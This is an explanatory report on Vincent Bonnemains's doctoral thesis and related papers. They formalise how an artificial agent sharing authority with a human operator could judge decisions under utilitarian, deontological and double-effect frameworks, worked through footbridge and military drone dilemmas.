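# Vincent Bonnemains's thesis on formal ethical reasoning and dilemma identification in human–agent systems

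## The thesis, its setting and its aims

*Formal ethical reasoning and dilemma identification in a human-artificial agent system* is Vincent Bonnemains's doctoral thesis about machines that face moral choices together with a human. Bonnemains defended it on 11 December 2019, according to the list of defences from ISAE-SUPAERO (2019), the aerospace engineering school in Toulouse. Bonnemains and the thesis supervisors, Catherine Tessier and Claire Saurel, all worked at ONERA, the French aerospace research centre. Tessier studies how to model ethical reasoning and sits on the defence ministry's ethics committee, according to a profile from CCNE, the French national ethics committee.

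In Vincent Bonnemains's thesis, an artificial agent is a program inside a machine that assesses a situation and computes decisions. The operator is the human who supervises the machine and shares decisions with it. Bonnemains asks how such an agent could recognise an ethical dilemma and judge each option from several moral points of view. An ethical dilemma is roughly a situation in which every available decision overrides some moral principle.

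Bonnemains and both supervisors, Saurel and Tessier, developed the model in two papers. *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (2016) gave a first version, which *Embedded ethics* (2018) revised and extended. ONERA's call for candidates for a follow-up doctorate, *Elaboration de justifications de décisions pour un agent autonome*, describes an earlier thesis that proposed a formalism for identifying and describing moral dilemmas and for computing judgements of the possible decisions. The call does not give that thesis's title, but cites the 2018 article for it, with Bonnemains as first author.

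### Why a machine might need ethical reasoning

Most automatic equipment never has to make a moral choice. A washing machine runs the same steps in the same order, and its designers can decide in advance what it will do. In *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents*, Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2014) contrast it with a scouting robot, which has to adapt to surroundings that nobody can fully predict. Autonomy in this sense means that the program itself generates possible courses of action and selects one.

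In 2018, Bonnemains and colleagues gave three examples of machines for which selecting an action carries moral weight. A search and rescue robot has to "choose" which victims to help first after an earthquake. An autonomous car that cannot avoid an accident has to "choose" what or whom to crash into. (The quotation marks around "choose" are in the original.) A home-care robot has to balance its user's privacy against the user's nursing needs. Whichever option the program selects, there is another outcome to regret, so ethical considerations have to be added to the usual criteria of reaching the goal and saving time and energy.

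They concluded only that certain machines, in certain contexts, need some kind of ethical reasoning. They did not endorse the bolder idea, familiar from debates about military robots, that a machine could be "more ethical" than a person. That idea assumes that all moral considerations can be compared on a single scale, which is rarely possible in real situations.

They also did not assume that a machine should reason as people do. They cited an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues on a variant of the trolley dilemma, the thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants judged the actor's behaviour differently depending on whether the actor was a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot. The authors therefore required that a human observer be able to regard the agent's reasoning as ethical.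 This standard is loose, since observers disagree, but it doesn't require anyone to accept that the machine has a conscience.

### Sharing authority with an operator

The "human-artificial agent system" of the title has two possible decision-makers. Under authority sharing, either the human or the artificial agent may hold the right to decide, depending on the situation. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais explained that authority sharing is needed to balance manual control and full autonomy. An operator who controls every vehicle by hand generally has great confidence in the system but has a heavy workload, whereas full autonomy offers fewer guarantees in an uncertain environment.

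The arrangement causes its own problems when the human and the machine conflict. In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) reported an experiment in which such a conflict led the operator to persist with behaviour that no longer suited the situation (perseveration) and to focus on one thing and neglect the rest. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, designed a controller for these conflicts. It uses a graph of the resources that both agents can control, and adapts the behaviour of one or the other when they conflict over a resource.

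Those studies treat authority as an engineering and psychological problem. Belloni and colleagues added a moral problem with their own example, in which a failure forces an unmanned aircraft to crash. It can reach only two sites, an outpost where the operator's relatives are or a small village. The operator can pick the site, leave the decision to the artificial agent, or step in once the agent has decided. Belloni and colleagues left open whether the agent may take authority away from an operator with such a personal stake, and whether it should explain the conflict and negotiate instead.

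In the 2016 paper, which belongs to this line of work, Bonnemains and colleagues presented their model as part of a larger project to design an authority-sharing manager between a robot and a human, for when the pair faces a decision with ethical issues. The possible decisions would have to be weighed using arguments that may differ with each party's point of view. The 2018 article does not mention the manager and describes a more concrete use. When authority is shared, the machine could suggest decisions to the operator and give arguments for and against each, drawn from ethical frameworks that the operator might not have considered.

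### The ETHICAA project

The work was also part of ETHICAA ("Ethics and Autonomous Agents"), a project that the French National Research Agency funded from January 2014. ETHICAA's *French National Research Agency Funding* lists a duration of 55 months and names Grégory Bonnet, of a computer science laboratory in Caen, as coordinator. ONERA was one of six partners, with other laboratories, engineering schools and a knowledge-management company, and the team included researchers in the humanities. Bonnemains and Tessier helped write *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), the white paper that set out the project's results.

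The project's two guiding questions were what elements make it possible to appraise a situation involving both ethics and autonomous agents, and what formal tools would let such agents reason with ethical principles. The members deliberately spoke of ethics rather than morality. In the French usage they adopted, morality prescribes, while ethics is a reflection on what to do in a particular context. Bonnemains and colleagues likewise described ethics in 2018 as mostly a thought process that has to proceed case by case.

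Throughout, the thesis work follows ETHICAA in preferring ethics by reasoning to ethics by design. The agent holds an explicit representation of principles and reasons with it, instead of having acceptable behaviour built in from the start. It can therefore offer an operator arguments and justifications for its decisions, which built-in behaviour does not provide.

In 2014, Belloni and colleagues set out the original plan, in which the team would build a framework able to represent several ethical principles, then find methods for detecting ethical conflicts, and then combine the principles to manage those conflicts. The title of the thesis names the first two steps almost word for word. The plan included disagreement between an agent and its operator as one kind of conflict, and GREYC, the Caen laboratory, later listed authority sharing among the project's case studies in robotics.

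According to the white paper, a "value" or an "ethical framework" in a program is a piece of computable knowledge, much narrower than what philosophers mean by these terms. Containing one does not make a machine moral, and such a program does not exempt an application from review by an ethics committee.

### Written rules, learned ethics and mixtures

Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral considerations into programs in different ways. In what the 2018 article calls a top-down approach, designers write the rules themselves, such as "thou shalt not kill". In a bottom-up approach, the program learns its ethics from scratch. Hybrid approaches combine the two. In Ronald Arkin's design for autonomous weapons, for instance, the rules of war constrain the robot, and another module can tighten those constraints, but never relax them, based on the results of earlier actions.

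Bonnemains and colleagues objected to relying on rules alone because a program that has only rules cannot decide what to do when one rule forbids what another demands. Ranking the rules resolves some of these conflicts. For example, a motorway may have a minimum speed of 80 km/h while black ice calls for 30 km/h at most, and no driver can obey both. Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon, two members of ETHICAA, proposed ordering the norms according to context. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, another member, studied the conflict between the duty not to lie and the duty not to let someone come to harm. He used non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, so a rule can have exceptions, but somebody has to model every exception.

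The authors maintained that no such ranking can resolve dilemmas, though they asserted this more than they argued for it. A strict ranking would give an answer in the trolley case, but the answer would have no justification except the ranking, and an operator would learn little from it about what would be lost by the decision. Belloni and colleagues objected, more practically, that machines often cannot determine whether a rule applies. The laws of war require combatants to be distinguished from civilians, which depends on context that sensors and software interpret badly.

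The authors were also reluctant to have a program learn its ethics. A program that learns from people may learn their misconduct, and one that works out its ethics alone may temporarily stray from its goal to learn faster. They imagined a machine that robs, lies and kills before becoming an ethical paragon. They also had doubts about GenEth, a system by Michael and Susan Anderson that extracts general principles from examples, because a generalisation that holds across ordinary cases may give no "right law" for a dilemma.

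Bonnemains and colleagues placed their proposal in a further group, which overlaps with the others and consists of systems that give an agent a personal set of values or ethics. The most similar system is a model by Nicolas Cointe and colleagues in which an agent uses its beliefs, desires, values and moral rules to evaluate whether an action is moral, desirable or possible. Bonnemains and colleagues borrowed this way of judging decisions but found that the model did not detail how to determine whether an action is right or examine the action's impact on the world. They set out to add both, and to judge the same decision under several ethical frameworks.

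### Three ethical frameworks

An ethical framework is a moral theory turned into rules for judging decisions. The 2018 model has three, and the authors stress that each is their own interpretation, since philosophers do not agree on how to interpret any of them.

In utilitarian ethics, the best decision is the one that brings the most good or does the least harm, whatever the means. The authors chose it over other theories that judge by consequences, such as egoism, because they reasoned that most machines are meant to be helpful rather than selfish. The hard part is that someone has to say which of two outcomes is better.

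In deontological ethics, a decision is judged in itself, regardless of its consequences. The authors describe this as close to abiding by norms or to Kant's moral theory. A lie can be wrong because it is a lie, even if all its results are good.

The doctrine of double effect draws on both of the other frameworks. It permits an act with a bad effect if the act is not itself bad, the bad effect is neither the aim nor the means, and the harm is proportionate to the good. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing one man off a bridge would stop a trolley and save five people. The doctrine forbids the push because the man's death is the means of saving them. The authors included the doctrine because it can distinguish between some decisions that the other two frameworks cannot, and it has a place in the laws of war.

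In 2016 Bonnemains and colleagues left out virtue ethics, which judges the character of whoever acts, because virtues are complex human properties that are difficult to give an artificial agent. Two years later they were less categorical. They wrote that an agent has to show virtue over time, and that one generous act does not make it generous, but that people might come to see a machine with a system of moral values as virtuous. They left the question for future work.

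### The aims

The agent first needs a formal description of its situation. This description uses a small vocabulary of facts, decisions and events that avoids the ambiguities of ordinary language and that a program can compute on. The agent can then judge each possible decision under each framework.

It should then be able to explain those judgements, above all to an operator. The work evidently left much to do on this, because ONERA made justification the main subject of the follow-up doctorate. According to the call for that doctorate, an operator particularly needs reasons when the frameworks disagree about one decision, or when a single framework gives the same verdict on several decisions.

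The last aim is to recognise the dilemma, which in practice an agent must do before it can apply any of this reasoning. Bonnemains and colleagues expressly set this problem aside in their 2018 article. They acknowledge in a footnote that a machine must be able to identify a dilemma in order to deal with it, and add that some of the article's concepts might help. They therefore assume that the agent has already identified the dilemma in their test case, where a military drone can shield civilians or complete its mission but not both.

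Six months later, ETHICAA took up the question in the white paper for a practical reason. Many of a machine's decisions require no ethical reasoning, and an agent that could identify the ones that do could also raise an alarm and involve the operator. By December 2019, the thesis title included "dilemma identification".

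## How the formal model judges a decision

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier used the footbridge dilemma to explain their formal description of a situation. In this dilemma, the agent can push a man off a bridge to save five people from a trolley.

### Describing the footbridge

A fact, the basic unit of the description, gives one item (a person, a group or an object) one of two opposed values. Bonnemains and colleagues used two facts for the footbridge: whether the man is alive or dead, and whether the five people are alive or dead. Whoever builds the description has to specify the opposed values for each fact. In other situations they might be gain and loss, or gain and no gain.

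A world state is a list of facts with their current values. Here the initial state is "man alive, five alive". The function Event gives the event that results from each decision. Consequence takes that event and the current state and returns the resulting state, which contains the same facts, possibly with different values. From the agent's point of view, Positive picks out the beneficial facts in the resulting state and Negative picks out the undesirable ones, and no fact can be both.

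| | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Trolley hits the man | Trolley hits the five |
| Resulting state | Man dead, five alive | Man alive, five dead |
| Positive facts | Five alive | Man alive |
| Negative facts | Man dead | Five dead |

The scheme is close to event calculus and situation calculus, two established logics for reasoning about change. The list of facts includes only those whose values change as a result of the agent's decision, to keep it short.

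### Decisions instead of actions

Bonnemains and colleagues defined a decision as a choice either to do something or to do nothing and let the world evolve. Most of the earlier work they reviewed reasons about actions instead. They objected that the world also changes without the agent and that other agents act in it, so a model that contains only actions has trouble representing the choice not to intervene or to let somebody else act. An agent that stands still on the footbridge performs no action, but it has made a decision, which leads to an event and a resulting state.

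ETHICAA's white paper argues that an agent can be morally responsible for inaction. For example, an agent that chooses not to save a drowning child bears responsibility because it could have changed the outcome.

The model also rests on some large simplifications. The agent knows every possible decision and all its effects, and these effects are certain. On a real footbridge, a bystander would wonder whether the man was heavy enough to stop the trolley, or whether the five might jump clear. The authors acknowledged that real effects are sometimes uncertain or unexpected. The model treats all human lives as equal, which the authors call a strong assumption, made to avoid comparing the value of lives.

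### The utilitarian rule

Each framework returns one of three judgements. A decision is acceptable if it violates none of the framework's principles, unacceptable if it violates any, and undetermined if there is no way to tell.

The utilitarian rule starts from a ranking of single facts. This ranking is a strict order: no fact is preferable to itself, two facts cannot each be preferable to the other, and if A is preferable to B and B to C, then A is preferable to C. The order can be partial, so some pairs of facts may be unranked.

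One decision is better than another only if its positive facts are preferable to the other's (the "better good") and its negative facts are less bad (the "lesser evil"). With two options, the better decision is acceptable and the other is unacceptable. If neither is better, the result is "undetermined". With three or more options, an acceptable decision has to be better than all the others, and any decision that is worse than another is unacceptable, even if no decision is better than all the rest.

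The model uses rankings instead of quantities, so it cannot do what utilitarianism is usually thought to do, which is subtract the harm from the good and compare the totals. If one rescue plan would save more people than another but also injure more, both plans would be undetermined, even if the extra lives saved far outnumbered the extra injuries.

In the footbridge case, both comparisons favor pushing the man. Five people alive is preferable to one man alive, and one man dead is less bad than five people dead. Pushing him is therefore acceptable and doing nothing is unacceptable.

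### The deontological rule

Under the deontological rule, a function called DecisionNature labels each decision good, neutral or bad. Good and neutral decisions are acceptable, and bad ones are unacceptable.

Bonnemains and colleagues stipulated that pushing the man is bad and that doing nothing is neutral, so doing nothing is acceptable here and pushing him is not. Neither paper gives a procedure for working out these labels. In 2016, they remarked that the task is hardest when the agent does not act. For example, it is hard to say whether not reacting is bad when the agent sees someone lying to someone else.

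### The rule for double effect

The doctrine of double effect includes the deontological requirement that a decision be good or neutral in itself. It adds tests of means and proportionality, and a decision must pass all three to be acceptable.

Under the means test, no negative fact may be a way of obtaining a positive fact. The test uses an operator from temporal logic. The formula *p ⊢ Fq* means that the occurrence of *p* leads to *q* at some later point in every possible future. A decision fails if any of its negative facts leads to any of its positive facts in this way.

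The doctrine also requires that the agent not intend the harm. The model cannot represent intentions, so the authors assumed that the agent never wishes for negative facts.

Under the proportionality test, the set of negative facts must be proportionate to the set of positive facts. One fact is proportionate to another if it is less important than the other or close to it in importance, which depends on the context and the agent. For example, Bonnemains and colleagues considered traps, but not an atomic bomb, a proportionate response to cockroaches in a house. They wanted a richer measure than that of an earlier formalisation of the doctrine by Fiona Berreby and colleagues, which measured proportionality only by the number of lives saved.

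Pushing the man passes the proportionality test, because one death is less important than five lives. But it fails the other two tests, because it is bad in itself and the man's death is the means of saving the five. Doing nothing passes those two tests, because it is neutral and the deaths of the five are not a means of keeping the man alive. It fails only the proportionality test, because five deaths are out of proportion to one life. Both papers reach this verdict, but only the 2016 paper states the assumption about five deaths and one life.

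| Decision | Utilitarian ethics | Deontological ethics | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The result of the means test can depend on what the person describing the situation counts as the cause. In the formula, the man's death leads to the survival of the five. But his body stops the trolley, and the five would be just as safe if he survived the impact. When Bonnemains and colleagues explained the formula in words, they attributed the rescue to the push instead. The choice of cause doesn't change the final verdict here, since pushing would still fail for being bad in itself, but it could in a case where the act was neutral.

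### Does double effect forbid doing nothing?

The doctrine of double effect sets conditions for bringing about a harm. The model also applies the doctrine's proportionality condition to harm that the agent merely fails to prevent, so it can rule out doing nothing. This is unusual. In the footbridge case, philosophers generally use the doctrine to explain why pushing the man is wrong even though it would save more lives, and they take for granted that the bystander may refrain.

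This happens because Positive and Negative depend only on the resulting state, which does not record how each fact came about. The model therefore counts the man's survival as a benefit of doing nothing, although only the agent threatened him, and the five deaths as a harm of doing nothing, although the trolley was already on its way. In 2016, Bonnemains and colleagues noticed that their function from events to effects does not distinguish causing something from preventing what would have happened anyway. They added a notion of causality for the means test, but the proportionality test does not use it.

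The same paper works through the original trolley case, where the agent can move a switch to divert the trolley. The authors treated both decisions as neutral, and neither uses a death as a means. Moving the switch is acceptable under all three frameworks, while doing nothing again fails the proportionality test. The doctrine ordinarily permits a bystander to move the switch, but in the model moving it is the only acceptable decision, which makes it close to a duty.

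Applying every test to inaction has some merit. If doing nothing is a decision like any other, exempting it from one of the tests seems arbitrary, and a framework that never ruled out inaction would permit letting the child drown. A defender of the traditional doctrine could reply that the duty to rescue comes from elsewhere in morality, and that double effect was never supposed to supply it. This seems right as an account of the doctrine, but it leaves open what a machine should use.

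The choice also affects how similar the frameworks appear. Bonnemains and colleagues measured how often two frameworks judge a decision the same way. They concluded that double effect is close to both the consequentialist and deontological frameworks, which are quite different from each other. Their chart covers the two trolley cases and a drone case that the paper does not describe. On the four trolley decisions, double effect agrees with the consequentialist framework three times and with the deontological framework twice. If double effect accepted doing nothing, it would agree with the deontological framework on all four and with the consequentialist framework on only one. Most of its resemblance to consequentialism in these cases therefore comes from its unusual treatment of inaction.

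An operator reading these verdicts would need to know that "unacceptable" means only that a decision violates at least one principle of the framework. In the footbridge dilemma, both options are unacceptable under the doctrine of double effect, which provides no basis for choosing between them.

### Comparing sets of facts

Each set in the footbridge case contains a single fact, so comparing sets is trivial. With more facts, the agent needs an aggregation criterion, a rule that extends comparisons between single facts to sets of facts. The model uses two criteria adapted from work that Saurel and two colleagues published in 1993. Let *F* and *G* be sets of facts, and let *R* be either "is preferable to" or "is proportionate to".

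- **EachForOne:** *F* has the relation to *G* if every fact in *F* has it to at least one fact in *G* (∀f ∈ F, ∃g ∈ G such that f R g).
- **OneForEach:** *F* has the relation to *G* if, for every fact in *G*, at least one fact in *F* has it to that fact (∀g ∈ G, ∃f ∈ F such that f R g).

To show the difference, Bonnemains and colleagues added a fact to the footbridge dilemma: pushing makes the agent a murderer, which is negative, while doing nothing avoids this, which is positive. They assumed that saving five lives is preferable to saving one but not to avoiding murder, and that becoming a murderer is not proportionate to saving five people.

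| Question | EachForOne | OneForEach |
|---|---|---|
| Are the positive facts of pushing preferable to those of doing nothing? | Yes | No |
| Are the negative facts of pushing proportionate to its positive facts? | No | Yes |

For preference, EachForOne is satisfied because it requires "five alive" to be preferred to only one of the two positive facts on the other side, and it is preferred to "man alive". OneForEach fails because it requires "five alive" to be preferred to both, and it is not preferred to "not become a murderer". For proportionality, the pair of facts is on the other side of the relation, which reverses the results. EachForOne fails because it requires both harms to be proportionate to saving five lives. OneForEach is satisfied because it requires only one harm to be proportionate, and the man's death is, so neither criterion is stricter in general.

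The authors stopped at these comparisons, but the utilitarian verdict also depends on comparing the negative facts. If becoming a murderer is no less bad than five deaths, pushing wins on positive facts and loses on negative facts under EachForOne, while under OneForEach it loses on positive facts and wins on negative facts. Doing nothing doesn't win both comparisons under either criterion, so this one added fact changes a clear utilitarian verdict to "undetermined" for both decisions. Pushing would become acceptable again if a designer used EachForOne for the positive facts and OneForEach for the negative ones, and the authors explicitly allow combinations of criteria.

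OneForEach has a more serious problem as a test of proportionality, because an extra harm can help a decision pass. Doing nothing on the footbridge fails because five deaths are out of proportion to one life. If doing nothing also scratched the trolley's paint, it would pass and become acceptable under double effect, because a scratch is certainly proportionate to a man's life and OneForEach requires only one such harm. A decision with good effects and no harm would fail, because there would be no harm to compare with the good. EachForOne avoids both results, but neither criterion adds harms up. Because EachForOne checks each harm separately, a single important good can justify any number of lesser harms.

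### What changed between 2016 and 2019

The footbridge verdicts are the same in both papers, but the formalism changed. In 2016, Bonnemains and colleagues called the framework about consequences "consequentialist" and defined its preferences directly between sets of facts, assuming that these preferences formed a strict order. Two years later, they narrowed the framework to utilitarian ethics and began with preferences between single facts. They also introduced fields, categories such as human lives and goods, to rank facts that cannot be compared directly. An agent can then derive comparisons between sets instead of needing one for every pair. They warned that the derived comparison may lose the properties of a strict order.

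The aggregation criteria already existed in 2016 under other names. EachForOne was called the "democratic" criterion and OneForEach the "elitist" one, and both applied only to proportionality. The 2018 article extended them to preferences.

The 2016 model was more cautious than the later version. It allowed the nature of a decision to be undetermined for lack of information, in which case the deontological judgement was undetermined too. The later version allows only good, neutral and bad. According to the article that presents it, judging the nature of some decisions can be "tricky or even impossible", but the revised deontological rule does not cover such cases.

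Neither version has a rule for combining the frameworks' judgements into one decision. Both papers mention game theory, voting systems and multi-criteria methods as possible ways to compare the judgements. Both also list virtue ethics and a system of partially ordered moral values as future work, so neither was complete as of the 2018 article.

ONERA's call for the follow-up doctorate, which has a 2019 reference number, suggests that the set of frameworks still needed expanding. The next student was to survey ethical frameworks to add further points of view, and to define the concepts the existing formalism would need to include them. The call does not list virtue ethics, ranked values or uncertain effects among the earlier thesis's results.

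## The drone dilemma and the choices hidden in the model

In the footbridge dilemma, every fact concerns human lives, so counting lives is enough to compare them. The drone dilemma sets people against military equipment, and the two have no common unit. Bonnemains and colleagues devised this case and worked through it in 2018. It is probably the "UAV vs missile launcher" dilemma that they had listed without description in 2016.

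### The case and its four facts

The dilemma takes place during a war. According to intelligence reports, an automated missile launcher is going to target an allied ammunition factory of great strategic value. An allied drone is assigned to destroy the launcher, but before it can, a missile heads for a supply shed close to civilians.

The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone, and the launcher is then likely to attack the factory. Or it can continue its mission and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory, but the missile destroys the shed and harms the people nearby.

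Bonnemains and colleagues described the situation with four facts, each belonging to one of two fields, humans or goods. In the table, a plus sign marks the facts they labelled positive and a minus sign those they labelled negative.

| Fact | Field | At the start | Shield the civilians | Pursue the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Humans | Safe | Safe (+) | Harmed (−) |
| Drone | Goods | Undamaged | Destroyed (−) | Undamaged (+) |
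| Goal | Goods | Not reached | Not reached (−) | Reached (+) |
| Factory | Goods | Undamaged | Threatened (−) | Undamaged (+) |

The authors were not fully satisfied with the third fact. The goal is "not reached" both at the start and after the drone's destruction, when the drone can no longer reach it. They suggested a third value, "compromised", and thought the model could accommodate it with small changes.

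### The verdicts

The story gives neither the number of civilians nor the value of the factory, so Bonnemains and colleagues computed the utilitarian judgement in two ways. One assumes that facts from different fields can't be compared, in which case neither decision is better and the judgement of both is undetermined.

The other way is to rank humans above goods. Any positive fact about humans is then preferable to any positive fact about goods, and any negative fact about humans is worse than any negative fact about goods. "Humans safe" is therefore preferable to each of the three benefits of pursuing the mission, and "humans harmed" is worse than each of the three losses from shielding. Shielding the civilians is preferable in both comparisons under either aggregation criterion, so it is acceptable and pursuing the mission is unacceptable.

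Both decisions are acceptable under deontological ethics because the authors assumed, without giving a reason, that both are good in this context.

Double effect uses the same labels, so both decisions pass its first test. Shielding fails the means test because the modellers entered the formula *drone destroyed ⊢ F humans safe*, which makes a negative fact the means to a positive one. Pursuing the mission passes because harm to the civilians does not help preserve the drone, reach the goal or protect the factory.

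For the proportionality test, the authors assumed that each loss of goods is proportionate to keeping humans safe. They also assumed that harm to humans is proportionate to keeping the factory undamaged, but not to keeping the drone undamaged. Shielding passes under both aggregation criteria. Pursuing the mission passes under EachForOne, because the harm has to be proportionate to only one of the three benefits, and it is proportionate to keeping the factory undamaged. It fails under OneForEach, because the harm has to be proportionate to all three, and it is not proportionate to keeping the drone undamaged.

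| Decision | Utilitarian ethics, humans ranked above goods | Deontological ethics | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield the civilians | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Pursue the mission | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable with EachForOne, unacceptable with OneForEach |

The 2018 article does not describe a program that ran this case or any test with people. The student's tasks in ONERA's call for the follow-up doctorate included experiments with participants acting as robot operators.

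### Changing the inputs

Changing a single input can alter any of these verdicts. Each row below changes one setting and keeps the others. Except for those on the ranking of fields and the aggregation criterion, the recalculations are illustrations added for this report.

| Designer's choice | Setting in the article | Alternative | Effect on the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of facts | No fact for the supply shed | Add the shed | Utilitarian: both undetermined. Double effect: pursuing acceptable with either criterion |
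| Positive or negative labels | Loss of the drone is negative | Loss of the drone is neither | Double effect: shielding acceptable |
| Nature of the decision | Both good | Pursuing is bad | Deontological and double effect: pursuing unacceptable |
| Cause of the rescue | The drone's destruction | The interception | Double effect: shielding acceptable |
| Ranking of fields | Humans above goods | No ranking | Utilitarian: both undetermined |
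| Proportionality | Harm to humans is proportionate to saving the factory | It is not | Double effect: pursuing unacceptable with either criterion |
| Aggregation criterion | Both tried | Choose one | Double effect: pursuing acceptable or unacceptable |

Suppose a designer labels pursuing the mission bad because it means letting a missile hit civilians. The decision then fails under deontological ethics and fails the first test of double effect, so the aggregation criterion no longer matters. It was already unacceptable under utilitarian ethics with ranked fields. With this one label, all three frameworks reject a decision that two of them could otherwise accept. The label is open to dispute because the decision can be described as either "destroy an automated launcher" or "let the missile through". Bonnemains and colleagues recognised that context affects such labels, noting that people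 would probably judge reporting a criminal differently from reporting someone in 1945.

The cause of the rescue matters more here than in the footbridge case, where double effect rules out pushing the man anyway because the act is bad in itself. The civilians would be just as safe if the drone took the hit and survived, so it is natural to attribute their safety to the interception rather than to the drone's destruction. Shielding them is good and proportionate, so only the formula about the drone's destruction makes it unacceptable under double effect.

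Adding the supply shed to the field of goods has the most surprising effect, because it makes both decisions undetermined even though humans still rank above goods. The shed survives only if the drone intercepts the missile, so it meets the model's condition for inclusion, yet it is not one of the four facts. With the shed included, the positive facts of shielding are "humans safe" and "shed intact". EachForOne requires the shed to be preferable to at least one of the drone, the goal and the factory, but the ranking of fields does not rank one good above another. Shielding therefore loses the comparison of positive facts under EachForOne. It also loses the comparison of negative facts under OneForEach, because none of its losses ranks as less bad than losing the shed. Pursuing the mission does not win either, so neither decision is preferred.

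A designer could restore the verdict by using OneForEach for the positive facts and EachForOne for the negative ones. The reverse pairing made pushing acceptable again in the extended footbridge case, so no single pairing works for both dilemmas.

Under double effect, adding the shed to the description makes the mission easier to justify. If losing a shed is minor compared with the drone, the goal and the factory, every benefit now has a proportionate harm, and pursuing the mission also passes under OneForEach. The mission becomes acceptable because the description includes more damage, which is the same flaw as in the scratched trolley example.

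### Must a drone refuse to sacrifice itself?

Bonnemains and colleagues drew the general conclusion in both papers that the doctrine of double effect forbids self-sacrifice. They counted this against the doctrine, suggesting that people may rightly expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019), by other researchers, also notes that the standard doctrine cannot account for self-sacrifice, and uses an augmented version that can.

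In the drone case, though, the trouble may come from the formal rule as much as from the doctrine. The means test makes no exception for losses that are small or that fall on the agent itself. In an example from the 2016 paper, Sam buys candy. Bonnemains and colleagues counted Sam's loss of money as a negative fact and judged it proportionate to having the candy, but they did not apply the means test. If they had treated the lost money as they later treated the lost drone, double effect would have forbidden Sam to buy the candy.

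One repair would be to limit the means test to harms that fall on other people. Sam could then buy the candy and the drone could intercept the missile, but pushing the man off the footbridge would still fail the test. The designer would have to record who bears each harm, which the model does not currently do.

### Lives against goods

The authors acknowledged a drawback to ranking whole fields. A fact in a higher field always outweighs one in a lower field, however much is at stake. "Humans harmed" could mean a cut hand or a hundred deaths, and either outweighs the factory. The authors wondered whether the drone should protect civilians whatever the consequences when their lives might not be in danger.

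They defended fields by arguing that a number of people and the financial value of strategic goods are quantities of different things. This is a good reason not to put both on one numerical scale, but it doesn't justify ignoring size altogether. The model cannot represent the judgment that a small harm in the higher field matters less than a disaster in the lower one.

The classification also depends on how far ahead the designer looks. The utilitarian rule applies only to the state just after the event, when the factory is "threatened" but still standing. If a later attack would kill workers there, each decision would lead to human harm, and the ranking of fields would no longer be enough to choose between them.

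The authors ranked humans above goods, yet in applying double effect they also assumed that harm to humans is proportionate to saving a factory. These assumptions do not formally contradict each other, because preference and proportionality are separate relations. To be proportionate, a harm need only be close in importance to the benefit, so a designer could consistently hold that the civilians matter slightly more than the factory.

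But the proportionality relation compares lives and goods directly, and Bonnemains and his colleagues had used fields because that comparison is difficult. They replied in general terms that proportionality depends on common sense, personal convictions and an assessment of the situation, so nobody can define it once and for all. They gave the example of losing a drone to save people, which few would dispute, but did not defend the assumption about the factory.

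A stricter test could leave the drone with no acceptable option under double effect. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) requires the benefits to outweigh the harm by a significant amount, so pursuing the mission would fail if harm to the civilians were close in importance to the benefits. Shielding would still fail the means test as applied in the model.

In their white paper, the members of ETHICAA pointed out that reducing ethics to logic could require a military drone to have a threshold of civilian deaths for deciding whether to fire, and they questioned whether anyone should want that. They also doubted that a machine could apply the proportionality principle of the laws of war to a real situation. The drone model has no such threshold, but its assumption about the factory serves a similar function and covers an unknown number of civilians.

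### Where the subjectivity lies

Bonnemains and colleagues ended their article with a long discussion of where the views of a designer, or of the surrounding society, enter the model. People select and calibrate the sensors that supply the facts, and they decide how to interpret the data. They collect data for a purpose, which tends to draw attention to whatever confirms that purpose. They also have to decide which consequences to include and for whom. In a military setting, particular circumstances may change which facts count as positive. The researchers did not explain how to establish the rankings the model needs, beyond remarking that designers have to set some and a machine could learn others.

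They concluded that a formal approach makes it possible to identify subjectivity and locate it more precisely, though not to remove it. The drone dilemma largely supports this. Someone who objects to a verdict can trace it to a particular line and reject that line, which is much harder with a moral opinion in ordinary prose. The formula about the drone's destruction is a good test of the claim, because they questioned the nature of decisions and the proportionality relation but not this causal link, which leads to the verdict against shielding. A reader can still find it, since it is a separate step in the derivation.

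The missing shed is harder to find because no formula mentions it, so checking the derivation line by line would not reveal the omission. A reader has to compare the list of facts with the story, and an operator in the field would have no written story to compare it with. ETHICAA's members accepted that nobody can trace all the consequences of a decision, so every description is selective. The formalism helps people examine the assumptions a designer has written down, but gives them little help in finding what the designer left out.

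### Why use several frameworks?

Bonnemains and colleagues argued that no single framework is enough because each has weaknesses. Deontological ethics does not distinguish between the drone's two options. Utilitarian ethics gives no verdict when the relevant facts are unranked, and the preferences it relies on depend on context. Their 2016 example is a person who would accept pain to stop a crystal glass from falling by putting out a foot, but would not cut a finger to get back a ring. The doctrine of double effect forbids self-sacrifice. They concluded that an agent should consider several frameworks to get the widest possible view of a situation.

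*Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), an ETHICAA report that Tessier helped write, supported the same idea by noting that people rarely rely on a single ethical principle, and so avoid getting stuck when one principle cannot decide between two options. The report recommends that an artificial agent reason with a broad range of principles and have a way to assess which of them leads to the most satisfying decision.

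Voting, one of the methods Bonnemains and colleagues suggested for later work, would not be neutral. Shielding the civilians is acceptable under two of the three frameworks. Pursuing the mission is also acceptable under two with EachForOne, but under only one with OneForEach, so whether the vote is tied depends on a technical rule about sets. The frameworks are also not independent. Double effect includes the deontological test, so with EachForOne, declaring the mission bad would remove both votes for it.

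Having several frameworks may also make it easier to defend a decision already made. Boissier and colleagues cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people combine parts of several principles to find arguments for what they already believe, although doing so can also change their minds. An operator who wanted to complete the mission could cite double effect with EachForOne, while one who wanted to protect the civilians could cite utilitarian ethics with ranked fields.

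## Recognising a dilemma and helping the operator decide

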